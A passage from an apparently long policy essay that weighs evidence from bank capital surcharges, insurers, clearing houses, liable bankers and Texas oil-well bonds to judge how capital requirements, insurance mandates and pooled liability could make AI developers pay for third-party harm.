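Without the adjustment, the 18.7-point drop shrinks by almost three-quarters and is no longer statistically significant. It also depends on only about 36 cases in which a bank was just below a threshold, and these holdings vary widely. One bank's grew about eightfold in a single year. Migueis and Peirce tested twelve activities with and without the adjustment, which gives 24 estimates for banks near an increase. Two of these were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

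The overall score, which determines the surcharge, hardly changed, and neither did a separate measure, based on market data, of how much capital a bank would lack in a future crisis. The data on the eight American banks that pay the surcharge contain only 40 observations. One of the few significant results is the opposite of what was expected: the value of the banks' outstanding securities grew 20 points faster when a bank was just below a threshold.

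Migueis and Peirce call their evidence limited and urge caution, which seems right. But their results don't show that the surcharge had no effect. For the overall score, the 95% confidence interval runs from growth about 4 percentage points slower to about 2 points faster, when average growth was 4% a year. The test also compares banks near a surcharge threshold with those far from it, so it would miss any caution the surcharge caused in all large banks alike.

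Other economists compared the banks with smaller ones, or compared their behavior before and after regulators named them systemically important, and got results more favorable to the surcharge. As Migueis and Peirce summarize them, Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm found that banks took less risk after being named, and Aurélien Violon and two co-authors found that the banks' balance sheets grew more slowly. But being named brings closer supervision as well as a higher capital requirement. Hans Degryse and two co-authors found that these banks lent less to companies, and they attribute most of that decline to the supervision.

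A study by Tirupam Goel, Ulf Lewrick and Aakriti Mathur found that less profitable banks shrank in response to higher surcharges, while profitable ones kept becoming more important to the financial system. Prices normally work this way, because those who gain most from an activity keep doing it and pay. That is acceptable if the price covers the harm, but if the price is too low, the richest companies go on doing too much of the activity. In AI, these companies also have the most capable models. A surcharge that costs $150 million a year would not change the plans of a developer that spends tens of billions on computing.

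### Looking safer on the day that counts

Banks can reduce the surcharge more cheaply than by changing their business. Much of the American score depends on amounts that a bank reports for December 31, so it can cut back in December and expand again in January, which economists call window dressing. Luis Garcia and two co-authors found that the largest banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, especially their derivatives and their dealings with other financial firms. Migueis and Peirce report that two other teams found similar cuts, one of them in American banks' derivatives.

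These cuts also make the evidence on thresholds harder to interpret. A bank that looks as if it held back for a whole year may have done so only in the last few weeks. The risk it poses to the financial system is then unchanged for most of the year, but it needs less capital all year.

The Federal Reserve's March proposal would replace several of the year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values over the year. The same approach would work well for AI, because developers' logs record usage continuously. Suppose a developer's agents take 100 million actions on a normal day but only 60 million on the day the regulator measures them. A charge based on that day is 40% too low. With a yearly average, one quiet day lowers the charge by about 0.1%. Averages don't help with measurements that are expensive to repeat, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, so a regulator would have to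 make those at random times.

Banks also window-dress around inspections. Gropp and colleagues cite a study of the European Central Bank's 2014 review of bank assets, which found that banks got rid of risky assets beforehand and bought them again afterward.

Banks can also change what counts as capital. A bank calculates its regulatory capital by subtracting items that may be worth little in a crisis from the shareholders' equity in its accounts. One such item is goodwill, the premium it paid over the book value of companies it bought. Banks in the 2011 exercise increased their regulatory capital by 16.2% from 2010 to 2012, but their equity by only 6.1%. Gropp and colleagues calculate that more than half of the increase in regulatory capital came from smaller deductions. Measured by equity, too, the rule did not make these banks raise more capital than banks outside the exercise.

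National supervisors had to approve each bank's plan, and some seem to have been lenient about what they let banks count as capital. Regulatory capital rose most relative to equity in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where credit was likely to tighten. A government worried about losing its AI industry could be similarly lenient. It would have plenty of room to do so, because much of a developer's value is in software, data and reputation, and regulators would have to judge how much of that value could be used to pay victims.

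### Whether fewer banks failed

None of these studies shows that a higher requirement prevented bank failures. Large banks fail so rarely that economists mostly use indirect measures, which give conflicting results.

In an earlier study, Goel, Lewrick and Mathur found that the largest banks became less likely to get into distress after the surcharge began, but economies were also recovering from the crisis then and regulators were introducing many other reforms. Dautović converts banks' credit ratings into probabilities of default and finds no significant change. For large banks, the estimate is a fall of 0.9 percentage points over one year for each added point of requirement, but its standard error is also 0.9, so the true effect could be zero or a useful improvement. Ratings also change slowly, so they may not reflect a recent improvement.

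The 2011 exercise did not reassure investors. The price of insuring a bank's debt against default moved no differently for banks in the exercise than for other banks, either at the announcement or over the whole period. Gropp and colleagues also find that the weakest banks' z-scores, which compare a bank's capital and profits with how much its profits vary, fell relative to those of other banks. This means the weakest banks had a thinner cushion against losses. These results are unsurprising for a requirement that banks meet partly through accounting.

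Over a longer period, higher capital ratios were, if anything, associated with financial crises, according to a historical study by Òscar Jordà and co-authors that Dautović cites. Investors and regulators may demand more capital when they see danger coming, so the correlation doesn't mean that capital causes crises. Still, the simple historical record can't be used to show that more capital made banking systems safer.

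The case that capital makes banks safer therefore depends more on arithmetic than on these studies. A bank with more capital and the same assets can survive a larger loss, but it is disputed whether its assets stay the same. The arithmetic is less helpful for third-party harm from AI, because capital that lets a developer survive an accident doesn't prevent the accident from harming others.

### From loans to defective products

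Two problems limit what an AI regulator can learn from this evidence. The first is that supervision often became stricter at the same time as the capital rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, the same year that the requirements in Dautović's study began. Comparing banks within a country removes changes that affect all of them equally, but the ECB directly supervised only some of them. If it made those banks report their risks more honestly, their average risk weights would have risen even if they had taken no new risks. A capital rule for AI companies would almost certainly come with inspections and incident reports, and it would be just as hard to tell which of them had worked.

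The other problem is that a risky loan differs from a defective product. A bank chooses a risky borrower because the borrower pays more interest, and the bank suffers the first loss if the borrower defaults. An AI developer can't charge extra for a hidden flaw, but it gains by saving time and money on testing, or by giving an agent more freedom than it can safely handle, and much of the harm may fall on outsiders. The findings about how much business banks did probably apply best to AI companies, since any company facing a higher cost can do less business or lose customers to a cheaper rival. The findings about how much risk banks took apply only where a developer can earn more from a more dangerous product.

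Capital requirements for operational risk would be a better guide, because they cover losses from faulty systems, misconduct and lawsuits. The British requirements come closest, since the Financial Services Authority adjusted them partly for legal and operational risks. Uluc and Wieladek measured how these requirements affected mortgages, but not whether the banks broke fewer rules or had fewer system failures. Those measurements would be useful because a bank whose capital requirement rises over bad controls may cut its mortgage lending and leave the controls as they were.

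Economists could find out by comparing countries that count a bank's past losses in its operational risk capital with countries that do not. They could look at fines, compensation to customers and system outages at similar banks in the two groups, before and after the rules diverged. Fines raise the requirement in the first group, so a badly run bank there would have both more fines and more capital, and the comparison would have to allow for this. Economists would also need to check that banks hadn't just become slower to admit their losses.

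## Evidence from insurers, clearing houses, liable shareholders and oil drillers

Besides bank capital, economists have studied other cases in which owners had more or less of their own money at stake: insurers after regulators stopped requiring capital for one kind of asset, clearing houses that risk different amounts of their own capital, bankers who were personally liable for losses, and Texas oil producers that had to guarantee the cleanup of their wells. The oil producers resemble AI developers most, because much of the harm fell on outsiders and many of the producers could not have paid for it.

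### Insurers whose capital charge disappeared

American insurers invest heavily in bonds, and they usually need more capital for a bond when its credit rating falls. An insurer that is short of capital therefore has a reason to sell a downgraded bond. In 2009, after the housing crash, regulators removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, but kept it for other bonds. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) studies the effects of this change. The 2020 version of the paper estimates that insurers needed over $18 billion less capital as a result.

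Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield (low-rated) assets in their bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had sold fewer of those they already owned. To check that the capital rule was the cause, Becker and colleagues used cutoffs in the reform, where very similar securities needed different amounts of capital.

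The results are good evidence that a carrying cost changes what companies do. The same insurers owned both kinds of asset, so their owners had the same money at stake and only the charge differed. In the published article, the effect is larger at insurers that were short of money. This fits the idea that a capital charge costs little to a company with capital to spare, and suggests that the richest AI developers would respond least.

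The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Selling a downgraded security passes its losses to someone else, whereas withdrawing a faulty model stops the harm. Insurers could also use public ratings to see which securities had become riskier, and AI products have nothing comparable. But a government might well give AI companies similar relief in a crisis, and the insurers' relief was still affecting their portfolios six years later.

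### Clearing houses that risk their own capital

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivatives trade and pays if one of them can't. It collects collateral, called initial margin, from each trader and uses a model to decide how much. Suppose the model puts a trader's largest likely loss at $6 million when it is $10 million. If the trader loses $10 million and defaults, the clearing house is $4 million short. Traders prefer low margins, so a clearing house that wants more business has a reason to underestimate their losses.

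Clearing houses set aside some of their own capital, known in the industry as skin in the game, to cover such shortfalls. Huang and Takáts's *Model Risk at Central Counterparties* finds that clearing houses with more skin in the game had lower model risk, meaning less danger that the model underestimates losses. The result holds for several measures of model risk. Other forms of capital had no significant link with model risk, and in the 2020 version neither did profits, which the paper used as a proxy for franchise value.

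Cautious managers might both commit more of a clearing house's capital and build more careful models, so the capital may not be the cause of the careful modeling. If it is, the effect depends on the owners losing money specifically when the clearing house's model fails. An ordinary capital requirement for an AI developer would not work that way, because the capital would absorb every kind of loss. A regulator could instead make a developer set aside a sum that it forfeits if harm exceeds the developer's own estimate. Setting the money aside in advance would solve one problem with the penalty Migueis proposed for banks, which is that a company ruined by an accident would never pay it.

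Copying the clearing-house approach for AI developers wouldn't solve the problem of rare disasters. A clearing house can check its risk model against market prices every trading day, even when nobody defaults, while a developer's estimate of a once-in-1,000-years accident could be badly wrong for decades without anyone noticing. Most of the people a clearing house can hurt are also members, who know what it does and have a strong interest in its models, unlike outsiders harmed by AI.

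### Bankers and shareholders who owed more than they invested

In nineteenth-century New England, bank managers could lose personal property if their bank failed. For a married man, that traditionally included property his wife brought to the marriage. From the 1840s on, the region's states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in new marriages. A banker who married after his state's law therefore had less to lose than one who married before it.

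*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference to study banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability fell the most. Age alone would not explain that pattern, although men who married later may also have been younger and more reckless.

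The bankers with less to lose took more risk but apparently didn't finance more new technology. A Cato Institute brief by the same economists tests this with the 1870 census records of about 1,000 manufacturers. Steam power required a lot of money up front, and manufacturers were more likely to use it in counties with more bank capital. Whether the bank presidents there had married before or after the law made no difference. This is some evidence against the common objection that liability discourages useful investment as well as reckless investment, though steam power is only one kind of investment.

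This case resembles AI in that the worst losses came in a rare, severe depression. But the laws changed how much the managers themselves could lose, whereas a capital requirement for an AI company mostly puts shareholders' money at risk, and a manager who owns few shares may hardly notice. The New England evidence concerns people who could lose their own homes, so it is compatible with Trout's doubt that $20 billion of company money would change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaves.

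Bank shareholders in many states also had double liability before the Great Depression. If the bank failed, they lost what they had paid for their shares and could also owe up to the shares' face value. Someone who paid $150 for a share with a face value of $100 could lose $250. Double liability gives owners more to lose but costs them almost nothing while the bank survives, because they keep the extra money unless it fails.

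Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, finds that from 1900 to 1915, banks under stricter liability rules had less volatile assets and a smaller share of risky ones. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when owners gain most from the option to walk away. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, also finds that double liability reduced risk-taking, but it did not guarantee stability in widespread crises, when many shareholders may be unable to pay what they owe.

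A study described in another Cato Institute brief compared single-liability and double-liability banks in New York and New Jersey from 1925 to 1932 and found no evidence that double liability reduced risk-taking. One possible explanation is that depositors have less reason to monitor a bank when they expect its shareholders to pay. This effect should matter less for AI harm to third parties, because they have no deposits to withdraw.

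### What Texas required of oil and gas producers

A company that stops using an oil or gas well has to plug it, usually with cement, to keep oil, salt water and methane from leaking out. If the company goes bankrupt first, the well is called an orphan, and the state may have to pay to plug it. Boomhower's online appendix to a study of Texas estimates the harm from an orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. Two-fifths of the state's producers had annual revenue below $87,000, so the harm from one orphan well could exceed what they took in that year.

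Before 2001, an oil producer in Texas with no significant violations in the past four years could pay the state $100 a year instead of posting a bond. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) describes the law that replaced this option. A producer had to provide $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket amount of $25,000 to $250,000 for all its wells. It could use a letter of credit, a cash deposit or a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the producer doesn't plug its wells. Until 2004, it could instead pay a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond.

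The law kept a version of the old exemption for producers that couldn't find a bond at a reasonable price, but the regulator made it very hard to get. By early October 2002, the regulator had heard 23 applications and granted one.

The bond requirement for oil producers was a financial responsibility requirement with the same purpose as a capital requirement, which is to prevent companies from escaping the cost of their failures through bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could measure its effects well because producers had to comply when they renewed their annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so in any given month some producers needed a bond and similar ones did not yet.

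### Which producers left

The table shows the share of companies already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year. The years start in March.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

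Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The smallest companies left most often, as Shavell's model of asset requirements predicts. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that, among these, the companies with the worst environmental records left. Exit rates then fell below their earlier level, perhaps because some of the companies that left in 2002 would have failed within a few years anyway, although rising oil prices also helped the survivors.

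The bond requirement reduced total oil production only slightly. Production at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% once they needed a bond, but larger companies with better records took over most of what they gave up. The share of the smaller producers' leases that changed hands each year rose from about 9% to almost 16% when the rule took effect. For their best leases, it rose from about 4% to 13%, so they were able to sell good wells. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that this production may have been doing more harm than good.

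Small producers objected strongly. The state comptroller warned that the rule was closing small companies and "adding abandoned wells for the state to plug." An industry group predicted that Texas would lose $60 million a year in taxes. Some insurers refused to write a bond unless the producer gave them the full amount in cash. From 1995 to mid-2002, producers had filed 2,833 bonds and forfeited only two, which suggests that some of the insurers' caution was excessive. But those producers had mostly posted bonds under the looser rules, so they may have been safer than producers who had avoided posting them.

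### What happened to pollution

Departing companies had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and after the rule was fully in force they left about 3. Relative to the number of leases, orphan wells fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of companies. The share of departing companies that left any orphan wells also fell by 4.6 percentage points compared with Louisiana, which made no such change to its law. Producers that quit during the first year without posting a bond could still abandon their wells, but the comptroller's warning did not come true in the longer run.

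Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease, counting from the law's passage in June 2001, and the decline was among small producers. This estimate is only just statistically significant. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% compared with Louisiana. The 95% confidence interval for the 51% figure runs from about 5% to 97%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The blowout records cover the state as a whole, so they can't be used to tell whether small producers were responsible for the improvement.

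### Why a small bond had a large effect

The bond for a 5,000-foot well was $10,000, while abandoning the well would cause an estimated $120,000 of harm. Boomhower estimates that plugging the well and cleaning up the site would cost the state about $14,300, and the producer could usually do it for less. A bond of about that size was therefore enough to make walking away unattractive, even though it was far smaller than the harm.

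An AI regulator could use the same method only where it knew of a precaution that reliably prevented the harm and could check that the developer had taken it. For example, it could make a developer post money for shutting down an old model or deleting stolen training data. No precaution prevents a model from helping someone make a virus as reliably as a cement plug seals an oil well.

Producers also paid a yearly fee for the bond. A producer with three 4,000-foot wells needed a $24,000 bond, which cost $2,880 a year at 12%, the highest rate the regulator considered reasonable. Companies in the smallest fifth had revenue of at most about $27,000, so the fee could take more than a tenth of it. Financially sound companies could pay much less. *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania* (Weber, 2021), a report funded by the Sierra Club, cites one insurer that charged its lower-risk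 customers no more than 5%.

Insurers priced the bonds by each producer's finances and safety record, which did some of the regulator's work of telling safe companies from dangerous ones. Under a plain capital requirement, no insurer does this screening. The Texas results combine the effects of the insurers' scrutiny, the cost of the bond, the money producers stood to lose and the exit of weak companies. The shift of wells to larger producers shows that exits and transfers mattered a lot. Violations also fell partly because companies that stayed improved their practices, but Boomhower's data can't show whether they were responding to their insurers or to the money they could lose.

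A bond may change very little for large, wealthy companies. The largest Texas producers did not leave the market more often or significantly change their behavior. Weber also cites a North Dakota study that found no measurable effect on drilling or production after the state raised its bonds from $20,000 to $50,000 per well and tightened other rules.

### How far an AI developer resembles an oil producer

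The harm caused by Texas oil drillers fell on neighbors and taxpayers and was often larger than the company's income, so the Texas case is the best available evidence on whether financial rules reduce third-party harm. But that harm was also frequent and easy to see. Texas could count orphan wells every month, and insurers had years of experience with producers of every size. A catastrophic AI accident may have no precedent that an insurer or regulator could use to compare developers.

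The companies differ too. A start-up that sells an AI agent is much more like a small oil producer than Anthropic is. In Texas, business moved from small, careless companies to larger ones with better records. If a similar rule drove small AI developers out of the market, their customers would move to the largest developers, whose models are the most capable and could do the most harm. Whether this made the public safer would depend on how much better the large developers' safeguards were.

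In Boomhower's model, large oil companies have another reason to take more care. A company with many wells is unlikely to have accidents at all of them, so it can use the value of its good wells to pay for an accident at a bad one. An AI developer with thousands of customers doesn't get the same protection if all those customers use the same flawed model.

Texas also gave its claims for cleanup costs priority over a failed producer's other creditors, including secured lenders. Without that priority, a company could have pledged all its assets to lenders and left nothing for the cleanup. People harmed by AI would need similar priority over a failed developer's suppliers.

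### Selling the liability

Producers also avoid cleanup costs by selling old wells to companies that may never pay for the cleanup. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Low-earning wells are the most likely to be sold, and their buyers tend to be smaller than the sellers. Five years after a sale, an idle well is 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that stayed with its owner.

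Some sales of old wells are efficient, because a small company with low costs can keep a well producing for longer. But a rich company also gains by passing the cleanup costs to a buyer that can go bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly pass on liability by selling or licensing an old model to a start-up with little money. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the original developer liable until the buyer had enough capital.

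The Texas bonds have also proved too small. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that they covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. The 2001 law set fixed dollar amounts, while cleanup costs grow. Weber found that plugging costs in Pennsylvania rose by about 5.6% a year, fast enough to double in 13 years. Blanket bonds widen the gap, since a Texas producer could cover 100 wells for $50,000, or $500 each.

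By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). Without the 2001 rule there would probably be more. But a fixed amount per well lost much of its value within a generation. AI models change far faster than oil wells, so a fixed amount of capital per model could be out of date within a year or two.

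## Capital compared with insurance, pooled liability and catastrophe bonds

A plain capital requirement leaves the regulator and the developer to judge which AI developers are dangerous. Insurance gives that judgment to an insurer, pooled liability gives it to competing developers, and catastrophe bonds give it to investors. Texas, for example, relied partly on insurers to judge which oil producers were dangerous. The arrangements also differ in how large a loss they can pay for.

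| | Who puts up the money | Who estimates the risk | Who monitors the developer | Loss it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | The developer's owners | The regulator or the developer | The regulator | Hundreds of billions at the richest developers, far less at a start-up |
| Insurance | An insurer | The insurer | The insurer | $25–50m per specialist policy in 2026, perhaps $2bn under a mandate |
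| Pooled liability | Competing developers | The regulator, by a formula | The competitors | Tens of billions |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Investors, with the help of a safety index | Independent auditors | $350–500m at first |

### When insurance beats a capital requirement

A company that couldn't pay for its worst accident has little reason to insure against it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, and so expects to lose $1,000. Insurance that pays $1,000 after an accident would cost $100, but the payout would all go to the victims and the person would still lose the remaining $9,900. Buying it would therefore raise the person's expected cost to $1,090. For this reason, companies will rarely buy enough insurance against catastrophes unless the law makes them.

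Shavell studies a mandate that requires a company's insurance and assets together to be enough to pay a set amount. If insurers can observe how much care a company takes, they charge careful companies less. In an earlier example, a person with $100,000 of assets gained only $100 from a precaution worth $1,000 to society. If that person must have $500,000 of cover, the same precaution cuts the premium by $500.

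An insurance mandate can also exclude fewer companies that ought to operate. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm. The best capital requirement is $50 million, which keeps out useful companies that have less. If the regulator required $100 million of insurance cover instead, a company with $10 million could pay the premium and enter. Companies that gain only $5 million from the activity would stay out, because the premium would exceed their gain. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe how much care companies take, the best insurance mandate always does better than the best capital requirement.

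When insurers can't observe care, insurance can make companies more careless. Suppose a company has $50 million, and its product has a 15% chance of doing $100 million of harm. A precaution that costs $2.49 million would reduce the chance to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the company an expected $2.5 million, so the company takes it. Now suppose the company must insure the harm it couldn't pay for itself, at a premium that is the same with or without the precaution. It pays about $8.8 million and has $41.2 million left to lose. The precaution now saves it an expected $2.06 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it. Shavell uses similar numbers to show that an asset requirement is sometimes the better rule.

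The previous model assumes that companies can't raise more capital. In Pitchford's model they can, and a rule much like compulsory insurance does exactly as well as an asset requirement. The leading AI developers can also raise capital, so for them the choice between the two depends mostly on whether insurers would judge the risk better than a regulator would.

### Whether insurers would judge developers well

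Weil thinks insurers would be able to price the risk of AI models, and points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Under the mandate he proposed in July 2026, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would leave it to insurers to judge which models are safe. They would look at a model's training compute, its safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys it. They would charge extra for whatever they couldn't assess, so developers would pay more for keeping information secret. Policies would last a year and cover the developer's whole business, and the insurer would reassess the price after a major change such as a new frontier training run.

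He concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect catastrophes too large for an insurer to pay for. Policy limits also keep premiums from reflecting the largest losses. An insurer that has promised up to $2 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $2 billion of harm or $2 trillion, so it has no reason to charge more for a product that could cause the larger accident.

Weil answers that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Weakened safeguards and failed containment led to the attack on Hugging Face, and they could also lead to something much worse. This is a good argument for containment and monitoring, but a weaker one for precautions against misuse, because a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a virus prevents few of the claims an insurer normally pays.

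Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect much less from insurers because of how insurers have handled cyberattack coverage. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption, and many avoided stricter checks for fear of losing business. Premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

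After a cyberattack, the lawyers that insurers provided sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers will also do more to limit their customers' liability than to prevent harm. If they are right, insurers can't observe care well, and Shavell's argument for preferring insurance to capital no longer holds.

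Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls to require, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which it can't do with a nuclear plant. Nuclear insurers also priced a rare risk with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor each year, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000.

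Trout also argues that a crude premium based on a company's size and activity would still slow the race between developers. That may be true, but a flat capital charge based on usage would also slow it, without requiring an insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but says that the research came before the job and that the company didn't fund it.

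### A mandate for catastrophes only

Trout agrees with the skeptics that an ordinary insurance mandate would achieve little. If the law required $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete to sell it before they understood the risk, and would exclude catastrophes if they could. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, with limits of about $2 billion or more.

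No insurer sells such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but that insurers probably wouldn't offer cover well above $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford.

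To create the supply, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't form one, the government would force insurers into a joint company that had to offer the cover. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to the developers, could borrow their engineers, and would benefit from safety research that helped all of them.

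The American nuclear industry has a mutual insurer whose members must also belong to an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, when a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator and got the utility's two top executives fired. AI developers might find it harder to accept inspectors from a body that their rivals partly control.

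Trout would not let developers meet the mandate with a pure captive, which is an insurer that covers only the business that owns it. Google and Microsoft already have captives. The owner bears a captive's losses, so the captive adds no outside money, and it isn't independent enough to restrain the owner. Trout objects to letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead for much the same reason. The objection applies to a flat capital requirement, because no outsider assesses the product's safety. It is weaker against a capital charge that falls when independent tests show a safer product.

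### How insurers treated AI in 2026

Most insurers were trying to cover less AI risk in 2026. More than 60 filed to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report sponsored by a nonprofit that promotes private AI verifiers. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of these requests. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest standard form removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI.

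The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim that involves "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone mentioned AI in a lawsuit. But insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file. AIG obtained permission for one and has no current plans to use it.

Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. But the most they will pay for these failures is often much lower than the policy's overall limit. A policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

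These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI. Developers can't buy enough cover because nobody sells it. Specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, as saying that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, explains that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

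A capital requirement for developers wouldn't replace the insurance that their customers are losing. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If an OpenAI agent costs an uninsured business $10 million and the business paid $50,000 in fees over that period, OpenAI owes the business at most $50,000, however much capital OpenAI has.

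The shortage of insurance may be temporary. CSIS cites two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think the fears are exaggerated and expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

### Whether to buy cover or hold capital

Where cover is available, a company that must hold capital against a risk could pay an insurer to take the risk instead. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, work out when that is cheaper. In their model, the insurer's premium is

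(1 + μ) × average payout + r × (expected shortfall − average payout)

where μ covers the insurer's expenses and profit, and r is what it costs the insurer to hold capital against bad years. A company without insurance pays its own losses. It also pays a capital charge, written here as q, for each dollar of expected shortfall. If full insurance removes the need for that capital, it is cheaper when

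(q − r) × expected shortfall > (μ − r) × average loss

Suppose a company's AI product causes an average loss of $4 million a year and has an expected shortfall of $100 million. With a capital charge of 6 cents per dollar of expected shortfall, the uninsured risk costs the company $10 million a year, of which $4 million is the average loss and $6 million is for capital. An insurer that adds a 20% markup (μ) to the average loss and has a 3% cost of capital (r) would charge a premium of about $7.7 million, so the company buys insurance. If the insurer's capital costs 8% instead, the premium is about $12.5 million and the company keeps the risk.

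An insurer can charge a developer less than it would cost the developer to hold its own capital against the risk, because the insurer uses the same capital to back many unrelated risks. The insurer loses much of that advantage if all its customers depend on the same AI model. A developer that already has more capital than the rule requires saves nothing on capital by insuring, so the rule gives it no reason to buy insurance.

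Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply their model to software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. One setting determines how suspicious an image must be before the software reports it. Choosing this setting for accuracy made the expected shortfall 77% higher in screening and 297% higher in diagnosis than choosing the setting that minimized it. An insurer can require the safer setting and check the software's logs, so it can observe the developer's care almost perfectly in this case, but no single setting controls the risk of a general-purpose model.

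A capital rule could require less capital of a company that has insurance. Under the 2006 Basel rules, insurance could reduce a bank's capital requirement for operational risk by at most 20%. If the company in the example had to keep $80 million of its $100 million of capital after insuring, it would pay $4.8 million for that capital as well as the $7.7 million premium, and insurance would no longer be worth buying. But a regulator has good reasons to limit the credit it gives for insurance, since an insurer may fail, dispute a claim or rely on an exclusion. An AI regulator could give more credit for a policy from a strong, independent insurer with few exclusions, and none for a policy from a captive insurer.

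The right credit for insurance also depends on what the capital is for. If the capital is meant to pay victims, a dollar of reliable insurance can replace nearly a dollar of it. If the regulator is using the carrying cost to charge for harm that nobody could pay for, insurance should reduce the requirement very little. The product discussed earlier, with a small chance of causing $500 billion of harm, needed about $16.1 billion of capital at a carrying cost of 3%. If its developer bought $2 billion of fairly priced cover, the requirement should fall by only about $65 million, because almost all of the $500 billion loss would still go unpaid.

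### Making competitors pay

Pooled liability can pay for larger losses than insurance because it draws on a whole industry's money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue.

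The main purpose of pooled liability is to make developers watch each other. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the other developers $60 billion. A developer responsible for a quarter of that faces an expected cost of $150 million a year, so it has a strong reason to press the rival to be careful. Friedman suggests that developers could share safety technology, agree on outside audits and form mutual insurers, with an antitrust exemption if they needed one.

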